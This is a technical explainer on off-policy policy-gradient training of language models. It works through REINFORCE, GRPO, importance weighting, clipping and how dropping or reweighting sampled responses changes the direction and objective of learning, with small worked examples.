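# Selecting and Reweighting Training Data in Off-Policy Policy-Gradient Learning

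## What is a policy-gradient update, and when is it off-policy?

Policy-gradient reinforcement learning trains a model on its own scored attempts. A language model receives a prompt, such as a mathematics problem, and randomly samples several responses. A grader gives each response a numerical reward. An update then changes the model's parameters to make high-reward responses more likely and low-reward responses less likely, and the updated model starts on the next batch of prompts. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao et al., 2026) contrasts this loop with supervised fine-tuning, where the training examples exist before training begins. In reinforcement learning, the model generates part of its own training data, so the data change whenever the model does.

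After grading and before the update, engineers often drop some responses or weight some more heavily than others. They usually do this to save computation or because an older version of the model wrote the responses. Whether it helps depends on how the update uses the responses.

A language model writes a response one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A model viewed as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt is called a *policy*. For a fixed prompt, π(y) is the probability that the current policy produces response y. The grader that scores responses may be a learned model or a human rater, but the simplest kind is a program that returns 1 if the final answer matches a known one and 0 otherwise. With such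 a grader, the policy's *success rate* p on a prompt is the probability that its response earns a 1.

### The REINFORCE update

Most current methods descend from an update rule that Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, named REINFORCE. After sampling a response y with reward r, the rule adds this quantity to the parameters:

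η · (r − b) · ∇ log π(y)

Here η is the learning rate, a small positive number, and b is the *baseline*, a number subtracted from the reward. The last factor, the gradient of the log-probability, is a list of how fast log π(y) rises as each parameter rises. Adding a small multiple of this list to the parameters makes y more likely, so the update raises y's probability when r is above b and lowers it when r is below b. The further r is from b, the larger the step. Because the probabilities of all responses sum to one, the other responses together lose whatever probability y gains.

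The logarithm comes from a short calculation. The quantity to maximise is the expected reward, Σ π(y) r(y), where the sum runs over every possible response. Its gradient is Σ r(y) ∇π(y), which nobody can compute directly because there are far too many responses. But ∇π(y) = π(y) ∇ log π(y), so the gradient equals

Σ π(y) · r(y) ∇ log π(y),

and this is just the average of r(y) ∇ log π(y) over responses sampled from π. A handful of samples gives an estimate of it. Put differently, ∇ log π(y) is ∇π(y) divided by π(y): a response that the policy seldom writes gets a bigger push on the occasions when it does appear, and this exactly offsets its rarity. Williams proved that with a single learning rate the average update equals η times the gradient of expected reward. The proof needs the responses to come from π itself.

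The baseline drops out of that average. Its contribution is −b times the average of ∇ log π(y), and

Σ π(y) ∇ log π(y) = Σ ∇π(y) = ∇ 1 = 0.

To illustrate the cancellation, suppose a single parameter sets the success rate p through the logistic function, and p is currently 0.25. The gradient of the log-probability is then 1 − p = 0.75 for a correct response and −p = −0.25 for a wrong one. With no baseline, a correct response contributes 0.75 and a wrong one contributes nothing, for an average of 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. With a baseline of 0.25, a correct response contributes 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625 and a wrong one contributes (−0.25) × (−0.25) = 0.0625, so the average is still 0.1875. But the variance of a single contribution falls from about 0.105 to about 0.047. A baseline is useful because it reduces the noise in the update without changing its expected value. Reward minus baseline is called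 the *advantage*.

The cancellation requires that the baseline not depend on the response it is applied to and that the responses come from the current policy. When the responses come from elsewhere, the choice of baseline changes the expected update.

### Group-relative REINFORCE and GRPO

A good baseline is close to the reward one should expect on the prompt, and somebody has to estimate it. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), for years the usual algorithm for this kind of training, uses a second network, typically about as large as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) replaced that network with extra sampling: draw a *group* of responses to the same prompt and use their mean reward as the baseline. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm*, write the plainest version of the resulting update as

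g = (1/K) Σ (rᵢ − r̄) ∇ log π(yᵢ),

where K is the number of responses in the group and r̄ is their mean reward. This is *group-relative REINFORCE*.

If two responses in a group of eight are correct, the mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25. Each correct response has an advantage of 1 − 0.25 = +0.75, and each wrong one has an advantage of 0 − 0.25 = −0.25. A correct response therefore gets three times the weight of a wrong one, in the opposite direction, and the eight advantages sum to zero. If all eight responses had earned the same reward, every advantage would be zero and the group would contribute nothing to the policy gradient. When each response has probability p = 0.25 of being correct, this happens about one time in ten, almost always because all eight are wrong (0.75⁸ ≈ 0.10).

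Strictly, the group mean violates the first of the two conditions, because each response's own reward is included in its baseline. Nathan Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), works through the alternative of comparing each response with the mean of the others. In the group of eight, this changes the advantages to 6/7 and −2/7, which are 8/7 times the old ones. When training is on-policy, using the group mean therefore scales the expected update by 7/8 without changing its direction, and a slightly higher learning rate compensates for this.

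Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), introduced in *DeepSeekMath*, also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In the example this is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433, so the advantages become +1.73 and −0.58. The division reweights the data across prompts, but not within them. It multiplies the advantages by 2.3 here, by 2.0 in a group with four correct responses out of eight, and by 3.0 in a group with one. Groups that are nearly all right or nearly all wrong therefore gain influence. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a proposal to remove the division for this reason. It also notes a drawback, since hard prompts with only one correct sample may be the ones most worth learning from.

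GRPO also works token by token. Every token in a response inherits the response's advantage A and enters the objective as

min( wₜ A, clip(wₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A ),

where wₜ is an importance weight and ε a small constant, both explained below. The algorithm averages these terms over the tokens of each response and then over the group, and subtracts a penalty for moving away from a fixed reference model. In its own experiments *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 responses per question and made one update per batch. Under that regime the policy being updated is the one that wrote the responses, every wₜ equals 1 (in exact arithmetic, at least), and the weights and the clipping do nothing. They matter only once the two policies differ.

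### Where off-policy data come from

Training is *on-policy* when the current policy generated the responses and *off-policy* when a different policy, called the *behaviour policy*, did. Staying on-policy slows training. In a fully synchronous system, each update waits until the last response is finished, and Gholipour and colleagues cite measurements in which generation takes from roughly 70% to over 90% of each training step. In their own traces, which had shorter responses, it took 49% and 58%. Much of that time is idle because machines that finish early have to wait for one very long response.

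The common remedy is to generate and train at the same time on separate hardware. The generating machines then use weights that are some updates old. A response's *staleness* is the number of updates between the model that wrote it and the model now training on it. In the experiments of Yao and colleagues, staleness depends mostly on how often the generator receives fresh weights and how far generation runs ahead of training. One of their configurations synchronised every 16 steps with an offset of 8. Long tasks increase staleness. Marek and Ryabinin (2026), in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of coding agents, whose attempts may end in minutes or run for days, and note that successive model versions can write different parts of a single response. Delayed feedback also increases staleness, because training continues to update the policy before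 the reward arrives.

Data also becomes off-policy when it is reused. PPO-style training often makes several updates on one batch, and after the first update the policy is no longer the one that generated the batch. Engineers may also store responses and replay them much later, when the policy has changed more. Or the responses may come from another source, such as a stronger model or a human expert. Nothing then keeps the two distributions close, so the behaviour policy may regularly produce responses that the current policy would almost never produce.

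The least obvious source of off-policy data is a difference in software between generation and training. The two usually run on different programs, each optimized for its own task. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that these programs assign different probabilities to the same token, even when the weights are identical. Responses generated with the current weights can therefore still be off-policy. One cause is rounding, which makes the result of a sum depend on the order of its terms. Marek and Ryabinin give an example in a 4-bit number format, where (0.5 + 0.5) + 2 gives 3 but 0.5 + (0.5 + 2) gives 2.

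The gaps are tiny per token. *How Much Training-Inference Mismatch Can On-Policy Distillation Tolerate?* (2026) measured an average difference in log-probability of 0.0008 nats (units of natural logarithm) for vLLM, a widely used generation program, at ordinary 16-bit precision. Over a response of 10,000 tokens, that average gap adds up to 8 nats, so the two programs' probabilities for the whole text differ by a factor of about 3,000. Such a system is off-policy by the strict definition, although the people running it would not usually describe it that way. In practice, it is more useful to ask how far off-policy the data are.

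### Importance weights and clipping

There is an exact correction for data from the wrong distribution. Write μ(y) for the probability of response y under the behaviour policy. For any quantity f(y),

Σ π(y) f(y) = Σ μ(y) · [π(y)/μ(y)] · f(y).

The left side is the average of f under the current policy. The right side is an average under the behaviour policy, with each f(y) multiplied by π(y)/μ(y), the response's *importance weight*. A response that is twice as likely under the current policy as under the behaviour policy counts double. Setting f(y) = (r − b) ∇ log π(y) recovers the on-policy gradient from off-policy samples, and the baseline term still averages to zero. The identity requires μ(y) to be positive wherever π(y) is. The behaviour policy's *support*, the set of responses it can produce, must therefore cover that of the current policy, because reweighting cannot make up for responses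 that are never sampled.

The estimate has high variance because the weight of a whole response is the product of the ratios for its tokens, and a product of many factors can become very large or very small. If the current policy gives every token of a 1,000-token response a probability 1% higher than the behaviour policy did, the weight is 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000. If every probability is 1% lower, the weight is about 0.00004. Real ratios fall on both sides of 1 and partly cancel, but the spread of the product still grows with length. The average weight under μ is always 1, so when nearly all responses have weights close to zero, a few very rare ones must have enormous weights. A batch of ordinary size usually contains none of these rare responses, which makes the estimate far too small. When a batch does contain one, that response determines almost the entire update.

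Practical systems therefore weight each token by its own ratio, wₜ, instead of multiplying the ratios together. This reduces the variance but makes the update biased. A token's ratio corrects the probability of that token given the text before it, but not the probability of having reached that text. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* makes this point about the part of the ratio that corrects for software differences. Yao and colleagues note that classical theory still guarantees improvement from such a biased update if the two policies are close enough. This condition is restrictive when the data are old.

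PPO and GRPO also use *clipping* as a safeguard. A token's gradient becomes zero when its advantage is positive and its weight is above 1 + ε, or when its advantage is negative and its weight is below 1 − ε, where ε is often 0.2. The token therefore stops contributing to the update once its probability has moved far enough in the intended direction. Clipping was designed for changes caused by training, and *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) argues that it does not address noise from mismatched software.

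### Where selection can act

A *selection rule* or a change of weights can enter this procedure at four points. The earliest is the choice of prompts, where an engineer can skip those that the policy nearly always solves or nearly always fails. Predicting this before sampling saves the computation needed to generate groups with no signal. After grading, the engineer can discard whole responses, such as some of the six wrong ones in the group of eight, but this doesn't save the computation that produced them. *Data weighting* instead multiplies a response's contribution by a non-negative number, such as an importance weight or a larger number for higher rewards. A weight of zero is the same as discarding the response.

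Finally, selection can act on individual tokens. A rule can remove some of a response's tokens from the gradient and train on the rest, and clipping is the standard example. Because GRPO uses clipping, running it on stale data involves selecting training data even if the engineer has written no filtering code.

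## How does choosing the samples change the direction of learning?

All the updates described so far share one form. Each is a sum, over the responses in the batch, of a number times the gradient of that response's log-probability:

g = Σ cᵢ ∇ log π(yᵢ), where cᵢ = (1/K) · wᵢ · (rᵢ − b).

Here b is the baseline and wᵢ is response i's data weight, which is 1 unless the engineer changes it. The *coefficient* cᵢ determines whether the update pushes the response's probability up or down, and how strongly.

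The gradients depend only on the model and the text, so a selection rule can change the direction of learning only through the coefficients. It changes wᵢ for the responses it removes or reweights. It may also change the baseline b, which alters the coefficients of the other responses. For example, if b is the mean reward of the responses left in the batch, removing a response with below-average reward raises b and so lowers every remaining response's reward relative to the baseline.

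### From coefficients to probabilities

The effect on probabilities is easiest to follow in a *tabular* policy, which stores one adjustable score (a *logit*) for each possible response and has no other parameters. A response's probability is the exponential of its logit, divided by the sum of the exponentials of all the logits. *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) gives the effect of a single term: reinforcing one response raises its own logit and lowers each of the others in proportion to that response's current probability. Adding up the terms of a whole batch, with a learning rate of 1, the logit of response y changes by

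Δz(y) = c(y) − π(y) · C,

where c(y) is the total coefficient of all copies of y in the batch and C is the sum of all the coefficients.

When the baseline is the mean reward of the same data, the positive and negative coefficients cancel, so C is zero and the second part of this formula vanishes. Each logit then moves by exactly its own coefficient, regardless of the current policy. When C is positive, the second part lowers the logit of every response in proportion to its probability, including responses that are not in the batch. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes this as an imbalance between "positive and negative gradient mass".

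A response's probability can fall even when its logit rises, because other logits may rise faster. To first order, a response gains probability only if its logit change exceeds the probability-weighted average change across all responses (*F-GRPO*, 2026). When the policy gives all responses equal probability, that average is zero, so each response's probability changes in the same direction as its logit.

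### Three responses, and the wrong winner

Yao and colleagues use a small example to show what can go wrong. A prompt has three possible responses, with rewards of 0, 0.8 and 1. The behaviour policy produces them with probabilities 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, so the best response is also the rarest. The mean reward of the data is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.58. With very many samples, the coefficients of group-relative REINFORCE are

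- 0.3 × (0 − 0.58) = −0.174 for the worst response,
- 0.6 × (0.8 − 0.58) = +0.132 for the second-best, and
- 0.1 × (1 − 0.58) = +0.042 for the best.

The best response has nearly twice the advantage of the second-best, 0.42 against 0.22, but it appears only a sixth as often in the data, so its coefficient is smaller. The three coefficients sum to zero, so they are also the logit changes, and they stay the same at every later step as long as the training data come from the same behaviour policy. At each step the second-best response's logit rises by 0.09 more than the best one's, so the second-best response eventually takes all the probability.

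The failure takes a while to show. If the current policy starts out uniform, with an expected reward of 0.6, the probability of the best response first rises to about 0.353 after three steps, because the worst response loses probability to both of the others. It then falls to 0.28 by step 10 and 0.01 by step 50. Expected reward climbs to about 0.835 at step 13 before falling back towards 0.8, so a run checked only up to step 13 would look successful. Starting with a good policy does not prevent the failure. A policy that begins with 98% of its probability on the best response and 1% on each of the others favours the second-best after 51 steps.

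If the current policy equals the behaviour policy at the first step, the data are on-policy and −0.174, +0.132, +0.042 is the true gradient of expected reward. Later steps can go wrong because these numbers never change. With fresh data, the mean reward would rise as the policy improved, and once it passed 0.8 the second-best response would have a negative advantage. With old data, the baseline stays at 0.58, so a reward of 0.8 always gives a positive advantage. *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues, 2025) proves the general version for tabular policies. When the baseline equals the mean reward of the data, training ends on the response with the largest product of behaviour probability and advantage. The stable points of on-policy REINFORCE are the optimal policies.

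If the worst response stays at 30% of the samples, this happens when the best response makes up less than about 23%. So the example doesn't require an extreme imbalance, but it does require a good response that is much more common than the best one.

### Four changes to the same data

The table shows how each of four changes affects the three logits. All numbers are for a uniform current policy and a learning rate of 1. The last column gives the result of repeating the update many times from that starting point.

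| Treatment of the data | Worst (reward 0) | Second-best (0.8) | Best (1) | Where learning ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.174 | +0.132 | +0.042 | Second-best |
| (a) Importance weights | −0.200 | +0.067 | +0.133 | Best |
| (b) Drop the worst, recompute the mean | 0 | −0.0245 | +0.0245 | Best |
| (c) Drop the worst, keep the old mean | −0.058 | +0.074 | −0.016 | 76% second-best, 24% best |
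| (d) Drop the best, recompute the mean | −0.178 | +0.178 | 0 | Second-best |

**(a) Importance weights.** Dividing the current probability of 1/3 by the behaviour probabilities gives weights of 1.11, 0.56 and 3.33. Each copy of the best response counts six times as much as a copy of the second-best, which exactly offsets its being sampled one-sixth as often. The mean reward under the uniform policy is 0.6, so the coefficients are a third of −0.6, 0.2 and 0.4. The logit changes are the same if the engineer leaves the baseline at 0.58. The coefficients are then −0.193, +0.073 and +0.140, which sum to 0.02, and subtracting a third of that sum from each gives the same logit changes as before.

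Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026) prove in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* that, without a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, the optimal policy is a stationary point only if the weights are proportional to the full-response importance weights, at least for every sampled response whose reward differs from the baseline. At a stationary point, an update leaves the policy unchanged. The optimal policy is not a stationary point in the unweighted example, because the logit changes are the same there as everywhere else.

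The weights correct the update on average, but they cannot reweight a response that is missing from a group. This behaviour policy samples the best response with probability 0.1, so a group of eight contains no copy of it 43% of the time (0.9⁸).

**(b) Drop the worst response and recompute the mean.** The remaining data contain six second-best responses for every best one, with a mean reward of 0.58/0.7 ≈ 0.829. The advantage of the second-best response falls from +0.22 to −0.03, and that of the best response falls from +0.42 to +0.17. Multiplying these advantages by the responses' shares, 6/7 and 1/7, gives −0.0245 and +0.0245. These figures divide by the number of responses kept, as Yao and colleagues do when they drop samples. Dropping the worst response is therefore enough to make the second-best response's advantage negative, without any importance weight.

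Dropping the bad samples corrects the off-policy bias here because only two kinds of response are left. The better response's coefficient is then always the product of the two shares and the reward gap, in this case 6/7 × 1/7 × 0.2, and the other's is the negative of that, so the update favors the better response however rare it is. With three or more kinds, the result again depends on how common each one is. Suppose that half of the worst responses had earned 0.2 instead of 0, and that the rule still dropped only the zeros. The mean reward of the remaining data would be about 0.718. The coefficients would be −0.091 for the 0.2 response, +0.058 for the second-best and +0.033 for the best, so the update would again favor the second-best response.

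The rule also slows early learning. Most of the early progress in the untreated example comes from lowering the probability of the worst response, and after filtering, no sample does this directly. After ten steps, expected reward is 0.62 with filtering and 0.83 without it. The filtered run does not move ahead until step 57.

**(c) Drop the worst response and keep the old mean.** Now the engineer computes the advantages first and filters afterwards. The coefficients of the two remaining responses are still +0.132 and +0.042, but the −0.174 that balanced them has gone, so C = 0.174. A uniform policy subtracts a third of this, 0.058, from every logit. The best response ends up at 0.042 − 0.058 = −0.016. It has the highest reward in the data and a positive advantage, and the update makes it less likely. (Dividing by the retained share of 0.7, as in the previous case, would enlarge all three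 changes equally and leave their signs alone.)

With only positive coefficients, the update becomes weighted imitation of the retained data. The logits stop moving when each response's probability equals its share of the total coefficient, which is 0.132/0.174 ≈ 0.76 for the second-best response and 0.042/0.174 ≈ 0.24 for the best. Training therefore lowers the best response's probability if it starts at one third and raises it if it starts at 0.1, as in the behaviour policy. With the untreated data, the direction did not depend on the policy's current probabilities. The limit reached here is the one that the theorem of Arnal and colleagues gives for a baseline below the mean of the retained data. Its expected reward is about 0.85, which is better than the untreated run's 0.8.

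**(d) The system drops the best response for an unrelated reason.** A length filter could do this if the best solution is over the limit. Two kinds of response are left, with a mean reward of 0.533, and only the second-best has a positive coefficient. This would also be true with the old mean. As in case (b), training favors the better of the two remaining responses, but here that is the wrong one.

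Learning on the untreated data would have ended on the second-best response anyway, so the filter's damage is clearer in combination with case (a). With importance weights, learning could find the best response in the unfiltered data but not in the filtered data, because the filter has in effect removed that response from the behaviour policy's support. The engineer who wrote the length rule may not have thought of it as a decision about rewards.

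### The same four responses, two different updates

The description "we discard some of the failures" doesn't specify whether a training run keeps the old mean or computes a new one from the remaining responses, and published methods differ on this. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *CPPO*, compute advantages over the full group and then keep the responses with the largest absolute advantages. Xu, Savani and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Rollouts are Useful*, choose the subset whose rewards vary most, then compute the mean and standard deviation from that subset alone. Yao and colleagues randomly drop surplus failures until there are as many failures as successes, and also recompute the mean.

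In the earlier group of eight, two responses were correct. If the first two methods can keep four responses, all three rules keep both correct responses and two of the six wrong ones. Under the procedure of Lin and colleagues, the four kept responses retain their original advantages of +0.75 if correct and −0.25 if wrong (before normalisation), which sum to +1. If the mean is instead recomputed over these four, it is 0.5, and the advantages become +0.5 and −0.5 and sum to zero. The positive sum under the original mean acts like C in case (c), pushing every response down in proportion to its current probability, whether or not it was in the group. In an ablation by Xu and colleagues, statistics recomputed on the subset worked better than those of the full group.

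Recomputing the mean is not always safer. If a rule drops every wrong response, all the remaining rewards equal the new mean and the group contributes nothing. With the old mean, the same rule trains the model to imitate its own correct answers. The method of Decugis and colleagues approaches this kind of training as the weight on failures shrinks towards zero. In their experiments, overweighting successes made the policy's *entropy* (the spread of its probabilities) collapse, while overweighting failures inflated it. They also point out that the optimiser matters. Under plain gradient steps, the push on a token that the policy almost never produces is negligible, because it is proportional to the token's probability. Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, rescales each parameter's step, so the many unsampled tokens can all move by a similar amount, in a direction set by the sign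 of the summed advantages. An unbalanced selection rule can therefore affect text outside the batch more than the tabular formula predicts.

### What changes when prompts share parameters

A language model uses the same parameters for every response to every prompt, rather than a separate logit for each response, so an update on one text changes the probability of many others. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, give an exact formula for this effect when gradient steps are small. The change in a response's log-probability is a sum over all training prompts. Each prompt contributes the covariance between the rewards of its own responses and their similarity to the response in question, where similarity is the inner product of the two responses' gradients. If every prompt had its own parameters, as in the three-response example, the terms from other prompts would be zero.

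Li and colleagues measured the difference by training a transformer with about 100,000 parameters on 64 single-digit multiplication problems. The grader accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer for each problem, and they varied how many problems shared the same accepted wrong answer. Before training, wrong answers made up 12.8% of the probability the model gave to accepted answers, averaged over problems. After training, this share was 2.5% when each problem had its own accepted wrong answer and 16.0% when all 64 had the same one. The 16.0% figure has a standard error of 5 percentage points, and whether the share ended above or below its starting level depended on the learning rate. But at every learning rate for which training converged, the final share was higher when more problems had the same accepted wrong answer. This trend almost disappeared when each problem had its own copy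 of the parameters.

When a grader rejects a wrong answer on one problem, the update also makes that answer less likely on problems where the grader accepts it. Dropping the rejected response removes this effect. Li and colleagues did not test filtering, but their result implies that the zero in row (b) of the table would not hold in a real model, where updates on other prompts can raise or lower the probability of the worst response.

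Responses to the same prompt also interfere with each other. A correct response and a wrong one may share most of their text, so penalising the wrong one can also penalise text in the correct one. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) reports that penalising wrong responses can lower the probability of correct ones or leave it almost unchanged. Reducing the penalty on the tokens most responsible for this effect improved GRPO in models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. This cannot happen in the same way in the tabular policy, where a penalty on one response raises the logits of all the others.

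The size of the problem is in dispute. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) compared the gradients of correct and incorrect responses, treating opposed directions as a sign of possible interference, and found little opposition either within a prompt or across the training batch. The two results may be compatible, because comparing whole responses can average out a conflict confined to a few tokens. Neither result justifies predicting a language model's behaviour directly from the table of logit changes. Arnal and colleagues are similarly cautious about their own theorem, since the mean reward differs between prompts and a model's average behaviour over many prompts is subtler than its behaviour on one. The arithmetic is more reliable as a warning that if a rule can reverse the direction of learning with three responses and no shared parameters, its description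 alone can't establish that it is harmless in a model with billions of shared parameters.

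## What objective does a selection rule optimise when the data are fresh?

The three-response example went wrong because the data were old and one reward lay between 0 and 1. A selection rule can do much less damage when the current policy writes every response and the grader only marks right or wrong. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) showed that for a large family of rules, the expected update is the gradient of some function h of the success rate p, and the rules differ only in h.

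### From weights to an objective

The gradient estimate averages Zᵢ ∇ log π(yᵢ) over K responses sampled from the current policy for one prompt, where Zᵢ is response i's data weight times its advantage. The theorem's one condition is that Zᵢ depends only on whether response i is correct and how many of the other K − 1 responses are correct. When s of the others are correct, let u(s) be the value of Zᵢ if response i is correct and v(s) its value if response i is wrong. Subtracting the group mean and dividing by the standard deviation both satisfy the condition. Dropping responses at random according to their rewards also satisfies it, if u and v are averages over the random choice.

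The proof has three steps.

1. The K responses are interchangeable, so the expected update equals the expected contribution of any one of them.

2. Hold s fixed. The response is independent of the others, so its expected contribution is u(s) times the sum of π(y) ∇ log π(y) over all correct responses, plus v(s) times the same sum over all wrong ones. Since π(y) ∇ log π(y) = ∇π(y), the first sum is ∇p and the second is ∇(1 − p) = −∇p. The total is [u(s) − v(s)] ∇p.

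3. Average over s, which follows a binomial distribution with K − 1 draws and success probability p. The result is κ(p) ∇p, where

κ(p) = Σ [u(s) − v(s)] · C(K−1, s) · pˢ (1 − p)ᴷ⁻¹⁻ˢ

and C(K−1, s) is the binomial coefficient. This is a number that depends on p alone. Let h be any function whose derivative is κ. By the chain rule, κ(p) ∇p is the gradient of h(p).

If a selection rule treats all correct responses alike and all wrong ones alike, the expected update for a prompt can only point along ∇p. The rule controls the *slope* κ(p) = h′(p), which depends on how much more a response receives for being correct when the rest of the group stays the same. If that difference is never negative and sometimes positive, h increases with p.

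With fresh right-or-wrong data, recomputing the mean instead of keeping the old one changes the slope but not the expected direction, so the choice matters less here than in the three-response example.

### REINFORCE, rejection sampling and GRPO

Without a baseline, REINFORCE has u = 1 and v = 0, so the slope is 1 and h(p) = p. Subtracting the group mean gives u(s) = 1 − (s + 1)/K and v(s) = −s/K. The difference u(s) − v(s) is (K − 1)/K for every s, so the objective is still p up to a constant factor, which is the 7/8 found earlier for groups of eight.

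Training only on correct responses can mean two things. If the engineer still divides by K, this is REINFORCE without a baseline, because wrong responses contributed nothing anyway. If the engineer averages over the correct responses alone, then u(s) = K/(s + 1) and v = 0, and the sum comes to

κ(p) = [1 − (1 − p)ᴷ] / p.

The numerator is the probability that the group contains at least one correct response. It approaches 1 as the group grows, so the slope approaches 1/p and the objective approaches log p. Davis and Recht call this rejection sampling, and show that a version that samples until it has a set number of correct responses optimises exactly log p. In a group of eight, the slope at p = 0.1 is 5.7, compared with 10 for log p, and it cannot exceed 8 however small p is.

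GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which in a large group is √(p(1 − p)), so the slope of the objective is 1/√(p(1 − p)), the derivative of 2 arcsin √p. Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2025) derived the same function independently in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*. In small groups the slope varies less with p. With K = 8 it is about 2.3 at p = 0.1 and 1.9 at p = 0.5, compared with 3.3 and 2 in the large-group limit.

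### Keeping equal numbers of successes and failures

Engineers often discard samples from a group until it has as many failures as successes, mainly for speed. We can derive the effect on the objective by the same reasoning. The calculation below is our own, not a published result, and applies to large groups.

The second step of the proof gives the average of ∇ log π over correct responses as ∇p/p, and over wrong ones as −∇p/(1 − p). Subtracting the second from the first gives

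∇p/p + ∇p/(1 − p) = ∇p / (p(1 − p)).

Random dropping doesn't change either average. In a balanced set, the mean reward and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the normalised advantages are +1 and −1. The update is then half of the difference above, and the slope of the objective is 1/(2p(1 − p)), half that of the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). Davis and Recht reach nearly the same objective by dividing GRPO's advantages by the variance instead of the standard deviation. With right-or-wrong rewards, the maximum-variance rule of Xu and colleagues produces a balanced set whenever the group has enough responses of both kinds.

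Yao and colleagues drop only surplus failures, and they recompute the mean without normalising. When p is below one half, the kept set is balanced, the advantages are +0.5 and −0.5, and the slope is 1/(4p(1 − p)). Above one half, there are no surplus failures to drop and the slope is 1. The two expressions are equal at p = 0.5. The objective behaves like a quarter of log p on hard prompts and is p on easy ones.

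| Treatment of the group | Slope h′(p) | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average over correct responses only | 1/p | 10 | 2 | 1.11 |
| GRPO | 1/√(p(1 − p)) | 3.33 | 2 | 3.33 |
| Balanced, normalised | 1/(2p(1 − p)) | 5.56 | 2 | 5.56 |
| Surplus failures dropped, not normalised | 1/(4p(1 − p)) below one half, 1 above | 2.78 | 1 | 1 |

Only the ratios within a row matter, since the learning rate absorbs any constant factor. The figures are for large groups. In groups of eight, the last rule has a slope of 1.58 at p = 0.1 instead of 2.78, largely because 43% of such groups contain no correct response.

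The last two rows also assume division by the number of responses kept. If we divided by the original group size instead, the last rule's slope for p below one half would be 1/(2(1 − p)), which is 0.56 at p = 0.1. Pooling the kept responses from all prompts into one average has the same effect, up to a common factor. So "drop the surplus failures" can nearly triple the weight of a hard prompt or nearly halve it, depending on the divisor, which a description of the method may not mention.

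Balancing correct and wrong responses changes a prompt's weight. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) trains on half correct and half wrong responses, keeps the baseline p̂ estimated from the larger pool, and multiplies the result by 1/p̂ to restore the intended prompt weight. But a balanced set with baseline p already has a slope of ½[(1 − p)/p + p/(1 − p)], which is 4.6 at p = 0.1. Applying the formula as printed gives a total slope of about 46 there, instead of the intended 10.

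The size of a step is the slope multiplied by the size of ∇p, which is small when p is close to 0 or 1. In the earlier one-parameter logistic example, ∇p = p(1 − p), which is 0.09 at p = 0.1 and 0.25 at p = 0.5. GRPO's steps at the table's three success rates are therefore 0.30, 0.50 and 0.30, while the balanced, normalised rule takes a step of 0.5 at all of them. This explains why two papers appear to disagree about GRPO. *CurveRL* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes it as emphasising very hard and very easy prompts, which refers to the slope. *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Heckel, Soltanolkotabi and Thramboulidis, 2026) describes it as focusing on prompts of intermediate difficulty, which refers to the step.

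In this setting, selecting responses by reward changes how much each prompt counts but not the expected direction of its update. To optimise the log-odds objective, an engineer could instead keep the whole group and scale its update by a suitable factor. Selection can still save computation in the update, and it changes the noise, which the theorem doesn't cover.

### What breaks the result

The proof needs responses from the current policy π, because it replaces π(y) ∇ log π(y) with ∇π(y). If a behaviour policy μ generated them, the sums contain μ(y) ∇ log π(y) instead. The average over correct responses then need not point along ∇p, and the baseline term no longer cancels. Sheng, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts*, show that this term pushes π away from μ, so a small gap between the two can widen with each update. They saved every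 response from a training run of a 1.7-billion-parameter model and repeated the original updates on them, starting from the same base model. Accuracy rose at first but had fallen almost to zero by step 100.

The result fails when there are more than two reward levels, even if the data are fresh. In the three-response example, if the current policy is still the behaviour policy, the true gradient raises the second-best response's logit. Dropping the worst response and recomputing the mean lowers it instead, and to first order this step reduces expected reward by about 0.002. The filtered update is the gradient of the expected reward among responses that the filter keeps, which does not depend on how often the policy generates the worst response.

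The same reasoning applies to filters on length or style, which treat two correct responses differently. If an engineer discards long responses and recomputes the mean over the rest, training maximises the success rate among short responses. This objective does not reward the policy for staying within the length limit or for getting long answers right. If the engineer instead uses no baseline and divides by the full group size, training with the same filter maximises the probability that an answer is both correct and short. Selecting by age matters only when a batch mixes responses from several versions of the model, and such a batch is already off-policy.

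### Is any objective preferable?

Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer another h over h(p) = p. With one prompt, the same p maximises every increasing h. With many prompts, a sufficiently flexible policy could reach p = 1 on all of them, which would also be optimal for every such h. They compare choosing h to choosing between logistic and hinge loss in classification, where the better loss depends on the task. They expect h to affect the course of training but find the effect hard to predict.

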